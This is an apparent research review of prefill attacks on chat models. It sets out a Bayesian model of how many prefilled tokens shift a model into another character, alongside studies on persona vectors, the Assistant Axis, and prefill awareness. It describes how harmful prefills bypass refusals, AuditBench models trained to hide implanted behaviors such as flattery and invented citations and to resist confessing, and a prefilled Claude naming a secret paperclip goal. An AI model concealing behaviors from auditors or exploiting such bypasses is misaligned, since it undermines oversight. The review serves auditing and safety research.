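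An invented calculation shows how little text this could require. Suppose the model initially gives 99% of the weight to an Assistant that would decline the request and 1% to an Assistant that would help. The declining Assistant would use an agreeing opening 0.1% of the time, and the helpful one 70% of the time. After the opening, the weight on the helpful Assistant is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.70}{0.01 \times 0.70 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.88.$$

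Both versions of the Assistant could share the same politeness, formatting and knowledge. The prefill would then change only the character's willingness to answer, so the result would still be a compliant assistant rather than the base model.

A prefill can bring out something from pretraining within an otherwise ordinary reply. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and prefilled its reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. Claude gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, then wrote a normal, helpful answer that didn't mention paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training taught this goal. More likely, the model had learned that the Assistant is an AI and filled the gap with a familiar idea about AIs. On this reading, the prefill added one trait from pretraining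 to the Assistant rather than bringing back the base model.

If the Assistant is one character among many, post-training might hold the model to it only weakly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles and recorded its average hidden state for each one. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's average state when it answered as itself, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Characters such as consultants and reviewers are at one end, and characters such as ghosts, hermits and bards are at the other.

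The axis affects safety as well as manner. Instructions to play a harmful character led to harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a role. Pushing the hidden states toward the Assistant end greatly reduced the harmful replies. Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler intervention, which changes a state only when it falls too low on the axis:

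$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is a floor set from the model's typical range. The formula raises $h \cdot v$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying it to several layers at once reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. They base this mainly on role instructions and long conversations, not on prefilling chat models. Emotional conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature moved the models away from the Assistant, while requests for help with code and writing kept them close to it.

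The same experiments suggest indirectly what a model would do after a prefilled reply. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous turn. So a practical question after a harmful prefilled answer would probably bring back the usual Assistant, though the earlier conversation still matters. When Lu and colleagues asked a harmful question in the second turn, replies were more often harmful if the model had been further from the Assistant in the first turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role instruction stayed in place for the second turn, so this experiment can't show how long a character lasts without that instruction.

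### Did post-training create the Assistant?

Parts of the Assistant seem to come from the base model. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the hidden states of the corresponding base models. They then had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". When they pushed toward the Assistant end, the speaker was more often a supportive professional, such as a therapist or consultant, and less often someone with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant grew mainly out of helpful human characters and that post-training added other associations, including being an AI.

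Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training. At 17 points in pretraining, they prompted the model to show each trait and then its opposite, and took the difference between the average hidden states. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states tests whether it controls the trait.

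Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final directions (1 would mean identical), but they could still change the traits of the fully post-trained model. Humor developed later than evil and was still weak at the end of pretraining. The supervised stage of post-training reduced only impoliteness, while evil and sycophancy fell mainly during DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the persona and post-training adjusts its "volume".

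That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The four traits are common in human writing, and none of them is refusal or the Assistant's identity as an AI. The steering test shows that the post-trained model still responds to an old direction, but not that the model uses this direction on its own or that post-training added nothing else. The study supports a narrower claim that many alternative characters are already available in a post-trained model, so a prefill only has to make one likely.

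Marks and colleagues themselves report evidence that post-training builds something a base model lacks. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message written in the user's voice. The message promised the model a task it liked if a coin came up heads and a harmful task it disliked if the coin came up tails, and the text stopped just before the result. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks and with the sides swapped, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually favored the outcome it preferred, even though it was writing as the user, while its base model stayed near 50%.

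In another experiment, which resembles a prefill, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a guide to making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant markers. A base model would probably continue it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a harmful opening simply returns the model to its base behavior, although the experiment covers one model and an extreme kind of content.

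Researchers have also found features in post-trained models that their base models lack. Many of these relate to refusal, questions about the model's emotions, or chat markers. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, they made up under 1% of the features. This could mean that post-training changes little, or that a few new features control the behavior that matters most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found seven features linked to refusal in Gemma-2 that were almost inactive during a harmful answer and became active on the inserted header. Their analysis tool had learned its features from the Gemma-2 base model, so those seven probably predate post-training, though their link to the header may not.

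The header experiment also fits poorly with the simplest form of the persona account. If the model treats the conversation only as evidence about a character, 500 tokens of harmful text should make a compliant Assistant very likely in the next turn, but well-aligned models usually refuse. Defenders could reply that post-training makes the Assistant so probable that a new turn outweighs the evidence of the old one, or that an Assistant might reasonably notice its mistake and stop. Marks and colleagues allow for a model that is mostly a simulator of characters but has extra mechanisms, such as a content filter, and say they are unsure how complete their account is. This combination fits the prefilling results better than pure simulation, because a character explains why the answer continues smoothly and a trained rule at the header explains why refusal comes back.

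### What prefills reveal in models that hide something

Auditors use prefills to look for behavior that a model doesn't disclose, and their results show that a prefill can bring out behavior that post-training added. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to test auditing methods. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favoring Russian interests in policy discussions.

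Sheshadri and colleagues taught these behaviors to some models with example conversations that showed the behavior, and to others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker used persuasive questions and prefills to get admissions, another model rewrote the revealing replies, and the target models trained on the rewritten versions. The stronger form of this training also penalized the original confessions.

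Before the training against confession, models that had learned their behavior from documents often admitted it when asked. Most of those that had learned from conversations didn't do so reliably, but prefilling got some of them to confess. The original Llama model had not learned these implanted behaviors, so a prefill that reveals one is drawing out something fine-tuning added, without undoing the fine-tuning. The prefilled model most resembles an assistant that has stopped concealing its behavior, much as a prefilling attack can produce an assistant that has stopped refusing.

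To compare auditing methods, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 various tools and let it question each model. The investigator then made 10 guesses at the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. They ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Prefills that the investigator writes itself | about 35% |
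| Many prefills that a helper model writes | 51.6% |
| Many invented user messages, written by the target model | 53.2% |
| Many texts to continue without a chat format | 58.0% |

Access to prefilling didn't help by itself. The investigator often chose openings that the target model would probably have written anyway, so these prefills revealed nothing new. The version with a helper model generated 20 or 100 varied combinations of instructions, questions and openings at once, which made it more likely that some would push the target away from its usual replies.

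Continuing plain text worked best, but most of its advantage came from the models trained on documents, where it found the behavior more than 80% of the time. Those models had learned about their behavior from plain text, so plain text was a natural way to retrieve it. The advantage therefore doesn't establish that the base-like mode generally reveals more than a prefilled assistant does. On the models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Training can evidently make a behavior harder to reach with a prefill, at least for the kinds of questions the auditors tried.

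A confession after a prefill also needs checking. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the models' hidden states to make them more honest, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Prefills carry a similar risk because an opening that presupposes a secret can lead the model to invent one, as the paperclip example shows. Auditors can check for this by giving the same prefills to the original model, which has no implanted secret.

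## How many tokens does it take to bring out a different character?

If a prefill acts as evidence about which character is speaking, a longer prefill should be stronger evidence. At some length the model should become more likely to continue as the new character than as the Assistant, and that length could measure how firmly post-training holds the model to the Assistant. No published study seems to have plotted how often a model takes on a character against the length of the prefill, but a short probability calculation predicts the shape of the curve, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring it.

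### A mixture of two characters

Suppose that a model's reply comes from one of two characters, which reduces the persona selection model to its simplest case. Usually the Assistant is speaking, but with a small probability $a$, the prior weight, the speaker is someone else, such as a grumpy lighthouse keeper. Write $D$ for the probabilities of the Assistant and $A$ for those of the alternate character. The model's probability for a whole reply is then a weighted average:

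$$P_M(y \mid x) = a\,A(y \mid x) + (1-a)\,D(y \mid x).$$

Now a user asks how to descale a kettle, and a developer prefills the first $k$ tokens of the answer in the keeper's voice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the keeper is speaking, and not the Assistant, become

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,\prod_{t=1}^{k}\frac{A(\hat{y}_t \mid x,\hat{y}_{<t})}{D(\hat{y}_t \mid x,\hat{y}_{<t})}.$$

Each token multiplies the odds by how much likelier the keeper was to write it. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the evidence the token supplies, in units called nats. A token that the keeper is twice as likely to write supplies ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, and a token that both would write equally often supplies none. If the prefill supplies $b$ nats per token on average, the odds after $k$ tokens are

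$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{bk},$$

and they are even at the threshold length

$$k_{50} = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The numerator is the log-odds against the character before any prefill, and the denominator is the rate at which the prefill reduces them.

| Prior weight of the character | Log-odds against it | Threshold at 0.7 nats per token | Threshold at 2 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 7 tokens | 2 tokens |
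| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 20 tokens | 7 tokens |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 39 to 40 tokens | 14 tokens |

The switch to a different character is abrupt. If a character has a prior weight of one in a million and each prefilled token adds 0.7 nats of evidence for it, the character would write 0.1% of the continuations after 10 tokens, 3.5% after 15, 55% after 20 and 98% after 25. A researcher who tried only 10 tokens would probably conclude that the prefill had no effect.

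Real tokens vary much more than this in how much evidence they supply. If the keeper would use a particular nautical oath 2% of the time and the Assistant one time in a million, that single token supplies 9.9 nats, as much as 14 average ones. The value of $b$ therefore depends on the text as well as the model.

### The same calculation as a theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) built a theorem on this calculation in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The theorem is about prompts rather than prefills, and it measures their length in sentences rather than tokens. Each sentence has a score for some behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the theorem gives the length of a prompt that makes the model's next sentence bad on average.

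The theorem has three conditions. The first is that the unprompted model is a mixture $\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$ of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component, with a fixed weight $\alpha$ greater than zero. The second is that the two components stay distinguishable. However many sentences one samples from $P_-$, the KL divergence of $P_-$ from $P_+$ on the next sentence must exceed some $\beta$ on average. The third is that the expected score of $P_-$ stays at or below a negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then, for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt of

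$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

For a small prior weight, the first term is almost exactly the threshold length. The other two terms cover the shift from even odds to near certainty, which adds only 3.7 nats when $\epsilon = 0.1$. The proof samples text from $P_-$. On average, this text favors $P_-$ by more than $\beta$ nats per sentence, so at least one text must do so, and using it as a prompt shifts the model's weight to $P_-$. This guarantees that an effective prompt exists, but not that any given prompt will work. With an extra condition that limits how much the evidence varies, Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts sampled from $P_-$ have the same effect.

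Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture condition alone barely constrains a model. The substantive assumptions are in the other two conditions. The third is especially demanding because it rules out an ill-behaved character that returns to good behavior after some continuation, which is what training on recovery is meant to produce.

To estimate the constants, Wolf and colleagues used the unmodified Llama-2-13B-Chat to stand in for the good component. For the bad component, they fine-tuned a copy on statements showing the opposite of a trait such as agreeableness. Across the behaviors they tested, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30, which corresponds to prior weights between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated $\beta$ at 5 to 20 nats per sentence. When they fed the chat model sentences from the bad copy, it began behaving like the copy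 within about three sentences, close to the length their fitted constants implied. A system prompt that encouraged good behavior delayed the change by about one sentence.

The results depended heavily on the format of the text. The estimate of $\beta$ used ordinary punctuation between sentences, because the chat model resisted the bad text in that format and could therefore stand in for the good component. The demonstration separated the sentences with the markers that delimit a user's turn, and the chat model stopped resisting. Under a fixed mixture, it should eventually have stopped resisting in both formats. Either the copy was a poor stand-in for a real component, or the prior weight and the evidence depend on the format. Both are likely true to some extent, so the agreement on three sentences supports the theory less than it seems to.

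### What the formula predicts, and where it breaks

Making a character ten times rarer adds $2.3/b$ tokens to the threshold, or about 3 tokens when $b$ is 0.7 nats per token. Making it a thousand times rarer adds about 10. Because the threshold length depends on the logarithm of the prior weight, large improvements in ordinary behavior look small on this scale. The logarithmic scale also makes it easier to compare very small weights. An ordinary test without prefills could not distinguish a weight of one in a million from one in a trillion, but the threshold lengths would differ by about 20 tokens.

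This comparison assumes that the two models have the same $b$, and post-training may well change it. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\beta$ was about five times smaller for a pretrained Llama-2 model than for the chat version. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior. Suppose, for example, that a character has a weight of 1 in 100 in the base model and that a prefill supplies 0.2 nats of evidence per token, so that the threshold is 23 tokens. If post-training cuts the weight to 1 in 100 million and raises the evidence to 1 nat per token, the threshold falls to 18 tokens, even though the character is a million times rarer.

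The evidence per token probably also falls as the prefill grows. If the alternate character is an assistant that complies, the harmful-reply curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat gives a rough idea of how quickly. The curve levelled off near 57%, so the calculation divides each rate by 57% before converting it to log-odds. Without a prefill, the model gave no harmful replies to 330 requests, which suggests a true rate below about 1%. The log-odds therefore rose by at least 5 nats over the first five tokens, or 1 nat per token. They rose by only 1.2 nats over the next five, about a quarter as much. Some of this slowdown may come from averaging, since the 330 requests surely had different thresholds and their average curve rises more gradually than the curve for any single request.

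In-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input, shows the same slowing. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions about itself as, for example, a narcissist would. It then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in character. As the number of exchanges grew, this probability stayed low at first, rose sharply near 50%, and flattened at a high value.

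Their model of the curve has the same two parts as the mixture, the prior log-odds and the accumulated evidence, but the evidence grows as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent below 1. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the hidden states, shifted the whole curve, as it should if it changes the prior weight. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities at held-out steering strengths. This tested new settings for the same characters, not new characters, and a yes-or-no answer is also weak evidence of character.

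If the evidence after $k$ tokens is $b\,k^{1-\eta}$ instead of $bk$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the threshold becomes

$$k_{50} = \left(\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{1-a}{a}\right)^{1/(1-\eta)}.$$

With $b = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a character with a weight of one in a million needs 48 tokens instead of 7, and one with a weight of one in a trillion needs 191 instead of 14, so doubling the log-odds quadruples the length. Using the simple formula to convert threshold lengths into prior weights would give badly wrong weights for such a model, though it would still rank models correctly if they shared the same $b$ and $\eta$.

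The simple mixture also predicts that the curve goes to 100%, because enough tokens will overcome any prior as long as each one favors the keeper. A curve that levels off below 100% contradicts this prediction, and the most interesting explanation is learned recovery. The mixture fixes the speaker for the whole reply, while a model that has learned to recover can change speaker partway. Suppose that at every token of an out-of-character reply the model has a 0.1% chance of returning to the Assistant, whatever the length of the prefill. Then $0.999^{200}$, or 82%, of replies stay in character over a continuation of 200 tokens, and a longer prefill doesn't raise that percentage.

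This barely changes the threshold length. For the character with a weight of one in a million, it rises from 19.7 tokens to 20.4. But if the chance of returning is 0.4% per token, the curve levels off at 45%, so there is no threshold length. Any report of a threshold length should therefore also give the plateau and the length of the continuation, since the first plateau would have been 95% with a continuation of 50 tokens.

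A plateau can appear even if the model hasn't learned to recover. The judge may miss some in-character replies, as with the Llama-2 harm curve. Tokens after some point may add little evidence about the character, if the Assistant would continue the text much as the keeper would. Or the average may combine characters that the model always adopts with others that it never adopts.

### A protocol for measuring it

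Lu and colleagues' 275 roles are a good starting point because they come with questions and a scoring rule. The team asked 240 questions per role, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted each reply into one of three classes. In a fully role-playing reply, the model takes on the role and never mentions being an AI. In a partial one, it shows some of the role's attributes but still identifies as an AI. In the third class, it refuses or ignores the role.

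The test needs characters at various distances from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models readily adopt nearby roles, such as a lawyer or a researcher, while still describing themselves as language models. A model playing such a role closely would still seldom pass the strict rule, so the partial class matters most for these roles. Ghosts and hermits are easier to score. Harmful characters could be added once the method works, though the model may refuse those requests for reasons unrelated to who is speaking.

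For each character, a researcher would write a reply of about 100 tokens in its voice to a harmless question, then prefill the model with the start of that reply, cut at a series of lengths. If each token adds 0.7 nats of evidence for the character, the chance that the model continues in character rises from 10% to 90% within about 6 tokens. Doubling the length each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) would locate this rise but give too few points to show its shape, so a second pass should test every token or two around it.

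A second set of prefills would separate length from content by expressing the same thing in, say, 4, 16 and 64 tokens. Under the mixture account, padding supplies little evidence, so these versions should work about equally well. If the 64-token version works much better, length itself has an effect. A third set, in the Assistant's own voice, would measure how often the judge reports a different character when the prefill hasn't introduced one.

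The judge should see only the continuation, because the prefill is written in character and a judge who read it could credit the model with words it didn't write. Scoring the speaker's voice separately from its choices is also worthwhile, because a model can take on a name and manner without acting differently. A follow-up question in a new turn would then test whether the character persists after the reply.

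The base model should go through the same test, because only the difference between the two models' thresholds can come from post-training. The base model's threshold is unlikely to be zero, since a lighthouse keeper is an unusual author in ordinary text too. There is some reason to expect both models to represent the same characters. When Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 27B base model on replies written by its chat version, the main directions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two models. But if $b$ differs between the models, comparing their thresholds in tokens is misleading, and comparing them in log-odds, in nats, is fairer.

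To get both numbers, the researcher can fit

$$s(k) = \frac{m}{1 + e^{L - bk}}$$

to the share of continuations in character, where $m$ is the plateau and $L$ the log-odds against the character at zero length. The curve reaches one half at

$$k_{50} = \frac{L - \ln(2m-1)}{b},$$

provided that $m$ is above one half. Sampling noise is a minor problem. With 200 replies at a given length, the standard error near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, and a curve with $b = 0.7$ and no plateau rises 17.5 points per token there, so the noise moves the threshold by about 0.2 tokens. Wordings and characters will vary far more than that. The error bars should come from resampling whole characters and whole prefills, not just replies.

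Open weights allow a further check that needs no judge. A mixture can never give a text less than $a$ times the probability that the alternate character gives it, so

$$\ln\frac{A(y \mid x)}{P_M(y \mid x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{a}.$$

A researcher can use the same model, instructed to play the keeper, as a stand-in for $A$ and add up the log-ratios along a text in the keeper's voice. If the mixture assumption holds and $A$ has a weight of one in a million, the sum levels off at or below 13.8 nats. If it keeps climbing for hundreds of tokens, the uninstructed model is not turning into the instructed one, however much of the instructed model's text it is given. This result could also mean that the stand-in was a bad one, as with the fine-tuned copy in the Llama-2 experiments. Models that detect inserted text would complicate all of these tests.

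### Adding up biographical facts

The closest published sweep of prefill length measured style rather than character. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) varied a prefill from 0 to 16 words and scored how much the continuation copied the source's phrasing. Several models showed almost no change at any length.

The closest curve for a character comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Before the real question, they placed up to 32 question-and-answer pairs, in each of which the assistant gave a first-person biographical fact that fitted a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin or Marie Curie, without naming the person. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether it answered as that person. A separate score measured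 how far its answers to open questions were in character. The table shows averages over 15 characters.

| Pairs before the question | Answers as the person | In-character rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The curve starts as the mixture predicts, with no effect for four pairs and then a quick rise. The average has a threshold of about 31 pairs and a plateau near 50%, but Sturgeon and colleagues report that the more famous characters reached 80% to 100% while the obscure ones stayed at 0%. The 31-pair threshold therefore describes hardly any of the characters, and the plateau is not evidence of recovery. A model that knows little about an obscure person may give that character practically no prior weight, in which case no amount of evidence can bring it out. Wolf and colleagues'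 theorem also requires a weight above zero.

The model didn't write the assistant turns in these pairs, so the method is related to prefilling. But its thresholds can't be converted into prefill lengths, because they count whole exchanges rather than tokens, and because each pair ends one assistant turn and opens another, which gives the model a fresh start.

In the same study, Sturgeon and colleagues also used prefills to test whether a model would defend its character's beliefs. They put a false belief from the character's era into the assistant's turn, such as Darwin's belief in a luminiferous aether, had the user reply that many experts disagree, and counted how often the model stood by the claim. After supervised fine-tuning on 300 in-character replies, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the person 98.4% of the time but defended the belief only 14.2% of the time. After open character training,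 a longer procedure, it defended the belief 62.3% of the time. Identity questions would barely have distinguished the two models, if at all, because fine-tuning alone had nearly reached the maximum score.

### When the trained character is the one under test

Sturgeon and colleagues took that longer procedure from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which includes a test called a prefill attack. In this test, training has replaced the ordinary assistant with a new character, and the prefill pulls the model back toward the assistant.

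Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and one that hides malice behind a helpful manner. For each character they wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the first stage, distillation, a larger model answered requests with the constitution in its instructions, and they used DPO to train the small model to prefer these replies to its own. In the second stage, introspection, the distilled model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they then trained it on this text.

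In the attack, the original model, which had no character training, answered a request. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. A classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had written the second reply. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many replies it identified and how often its labels were right. The maximum is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
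|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

All three models slipped back into the ordinary assistant's manner less often after introspection, the second stage of training, than after distillation alone. Introspection therefore changed something that ordinary first-turn replies might not have shown. Maiya and colleagues also told the models to drop any role-play and speak as their real selves. The models often abandoned characters that came only from a system prompt, while fully trained characters held up best on average.

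The prefill attack doesn't show how many tokens it takes, though, because the supplied text was always a complete reply of whatever length the original model wrote. The trained model then began its own reply after a new assistant header. The refusal experiments showed that a header can restore trained behavior that an uninterrupted reply would lose, so the scores may overstate how well the character persists within a turn. The classifier also had to choose among the 11 characters, with no option for a plain assistant, so an F1 score is not the share of replies in character.

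Turning the test into a measurement would take little extra work. The researcher would cut the original model's reply after 1, 2, 4 and more tokens, have the trained model continue from each cut, and add a class for the plain assistant. The threshold would be the number of ordinary assistant tokens it takes to bring the old Assistant back, and comparing the two training stages would show whether introspection raises it.

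### Personascope's two scores

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tests how deeply a model has taken on a character. It used 30 test items on models induced to be Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader or Marie Curie through a system prompt, biographical examples in the context or fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies. The items produce two scores. Persona-Adoption Depth measures whether the model claims to be the character and keeps the claim under pressure. Value Drift measures whether its behavior changes on questions involving values, and five of its six parts concern refusals and alignment.

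The adoption and drift scores often differ. GPT-4.1 said it was Voldemort whether it got the character from 32 in-context examples, fine-tuning or a system prompt. But when asked how a leader might silence critical journalists, the version with only in-context examples refused, while the version with a system prompt gave advice in character. Curie had high adoption and almost no drift because the character is not harmful. No configuration had low adoption and high drift, so in these tests a model's values changed only when its identity also changed.

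It may take fewer prefilled tokens to make the model call itself the keeper than to make it decide as the keeper would. A researcher who checked only the name would then underestimate how many tokens it takes to change the model's decisions.

With a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an adoption depth of 0.35, against 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Haiku rarely refused the identity questions outright, but it mostly answered them as the Assistant. It scored 0.43 for identifying itself as Voldemort, against 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason for the difference, though they had no version of Haiku without that training to compare.

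A mixture could explain the gap in three ways, and the score can't distinguish them. Haiku could give other characters less prior weight, draw less evidence from the same system prompt, or return to the Assistant more often after starting in character. Haiku 4.5 still accepts prefills, so a curve like the one described above could help tell these explanations apart. Only the third would lower the curve's plateau.

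Personascope's identity items include leading prefills, which are reply openings that steer toward the character. It doesn't vary their length, and it averages their results with those from other kinds of pressure into a score. "Depth" in its name therefore means resistance to being talked out of the character, not a number of tokens.

Leading wording had a large effect elsewhere in the tests. When Berczi and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself as a subordinate aide, 80% of the replies met the criterion, compared with none when they asked an open question. Open wording lowered the rate for Voldemort's in-character explanations of things he couldn't have known from 94% to 55%. The researchers now use open wording for all headline scores. A prefill also leads the model, and a longer one leads it more, which is a good reason to include the Assistant-voice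 control in any test of thresholds.

Most configurations had only 8 samples per item, but scores changed little on the four that Berczi and colleagues extended to 32. Their intervals cover only variation between prompts, not inconsistency in the judge's scoring or differences between training runs.

One Personascope result conflicts with Maiya and colleagues' findings. On GPT-4.1, a two-sentence system prompt produced at least as much adoption as fine-tuning, while in the smaller models the characters from system prompts broke easily. A commenter on the post suggested that model size might explain this, since larger models follow system prompts better. The fine-tuning method could also explain it, because Berczi and colleagues didn't use the introspection stage. Measuring adoption at several prefill lengths, with the same characters in a small and a large model from one family, would separate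 the two explanations better than another comparison of average scores.

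## What can make the measured depth misleading?

A threshold length depends on the model's training, but also on the text that researchers insert, the judge that scores the continuation and the tokenizer that splits the text into pieces. Prefill awareness is probably the largest source of error. A model that can tell it didn't write the start of its reply may return to its usual behavior for that reason alone, and researchers could mistake this for deep safety training.

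### How often models notice

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used questions unrelated to safety to test whether models recognize text they didn't write. A model that breaks off a harmful answer may have recognized that it didn't write the text, or it may only object to the content. A choice between indie games and blockbuster games avoids this ambiguity because the model has no safety reason to abandon either answer.

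GPT-5 wrote 3,000 such questions, and 1,527 remained after the team removed duplicates. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the team kept only the questions on which that model chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

The team then inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning, as the first 15 to 30 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. The text argued for either the option the model had preferred or the other one. Detection means the model answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether any of its text came from someone else. Resistance means the model's final choice goes against the inserted text, whether or not the model comments on it.

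Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the opposing insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those in its answer and 9% of those in an earlier reply. It never disowned text it had written. The table divides its responses by both scores. The two middle columns come from the published rates, and the outer two follow from the detection rates.

| Place of the opposing text | Detected and resisted | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting | Neither |
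|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Opening of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier reply | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the time when its reasoning had been altered, but in about half of those cases it hadn't detected the alteration. With an ordinary prefill, it went along with four out of five of the insertions it later disowned. Across all eight models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08, so a researcher can't estimate one from the other.

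Models may also recognize a prefill only when someone asks about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's explicit answer about a prefill depends on a mechanism that becomes active just before it answers. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns in each conversation and had 14 models simply continue it. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

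The detection rate depends on how the model is asked. For opposing text in the reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on inserted and on genuine text) of 72% when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could think first. A warning at the start of the conversation about prefills raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. An experiment on threshold length should therefore not mention prefills until the model has finished its continuation, and should ask the detection question in a separate copy of the conversation.

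### Style, preference and stray formatting

To find out what makes a prefill detectable, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. The change of style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. The change of style had little consistent effect on resistance.

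By contrast, the odds of resistance in all eight models were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text argued against the model's usual choice as when it argued for that choice. In the Claude models, whether the text matched the model's preference affected detection much less than resistance. Much of what looks like awareness in a continuation may therefore be the model returning to its usual preference, which is what a measure of depth should capture.

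A style mismatch can be fixed by writing the prefill in the model's usual style, but having the model write it isn't enough. The detection rates of 34%, 35% and 9% came from text that Opus 4.5 had written itself when instructed to argue for a given option. When Wang and colleagues also showed it five of its own ordinary replies to imitate, the rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

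This remedy doesn't fully work for tests of character. A lighthouse keeper's prefill has to sound unlike the Assistant, because the different voice is what shows that the keeper is speaking. When Wang and colleagues rewrote their insertions in pirate dialect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 99.7% of them, Opus 4.5 93.2%, Gemma 3 27B 33.3% and DeepSeek V3 0%. They caution that such extreme styles may also lead a model to role-play, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the others. The best available control is probably to instruct the tested model to write the prefill as the keeper, and to report how often it disowns the text at each length.

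Formatting can also reveal to a model that a message was prefilled. Inspect, the software that ran the tests, added tags to the end of some assistant messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags appeared in the raw requests to the models but not in the transcripts that the researchers read. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Its attribution rate (apparently the share of messages it said it hadn't written) was 34% on chat conversations with the tags and 10% without them. On coding tasks, the tags lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points.

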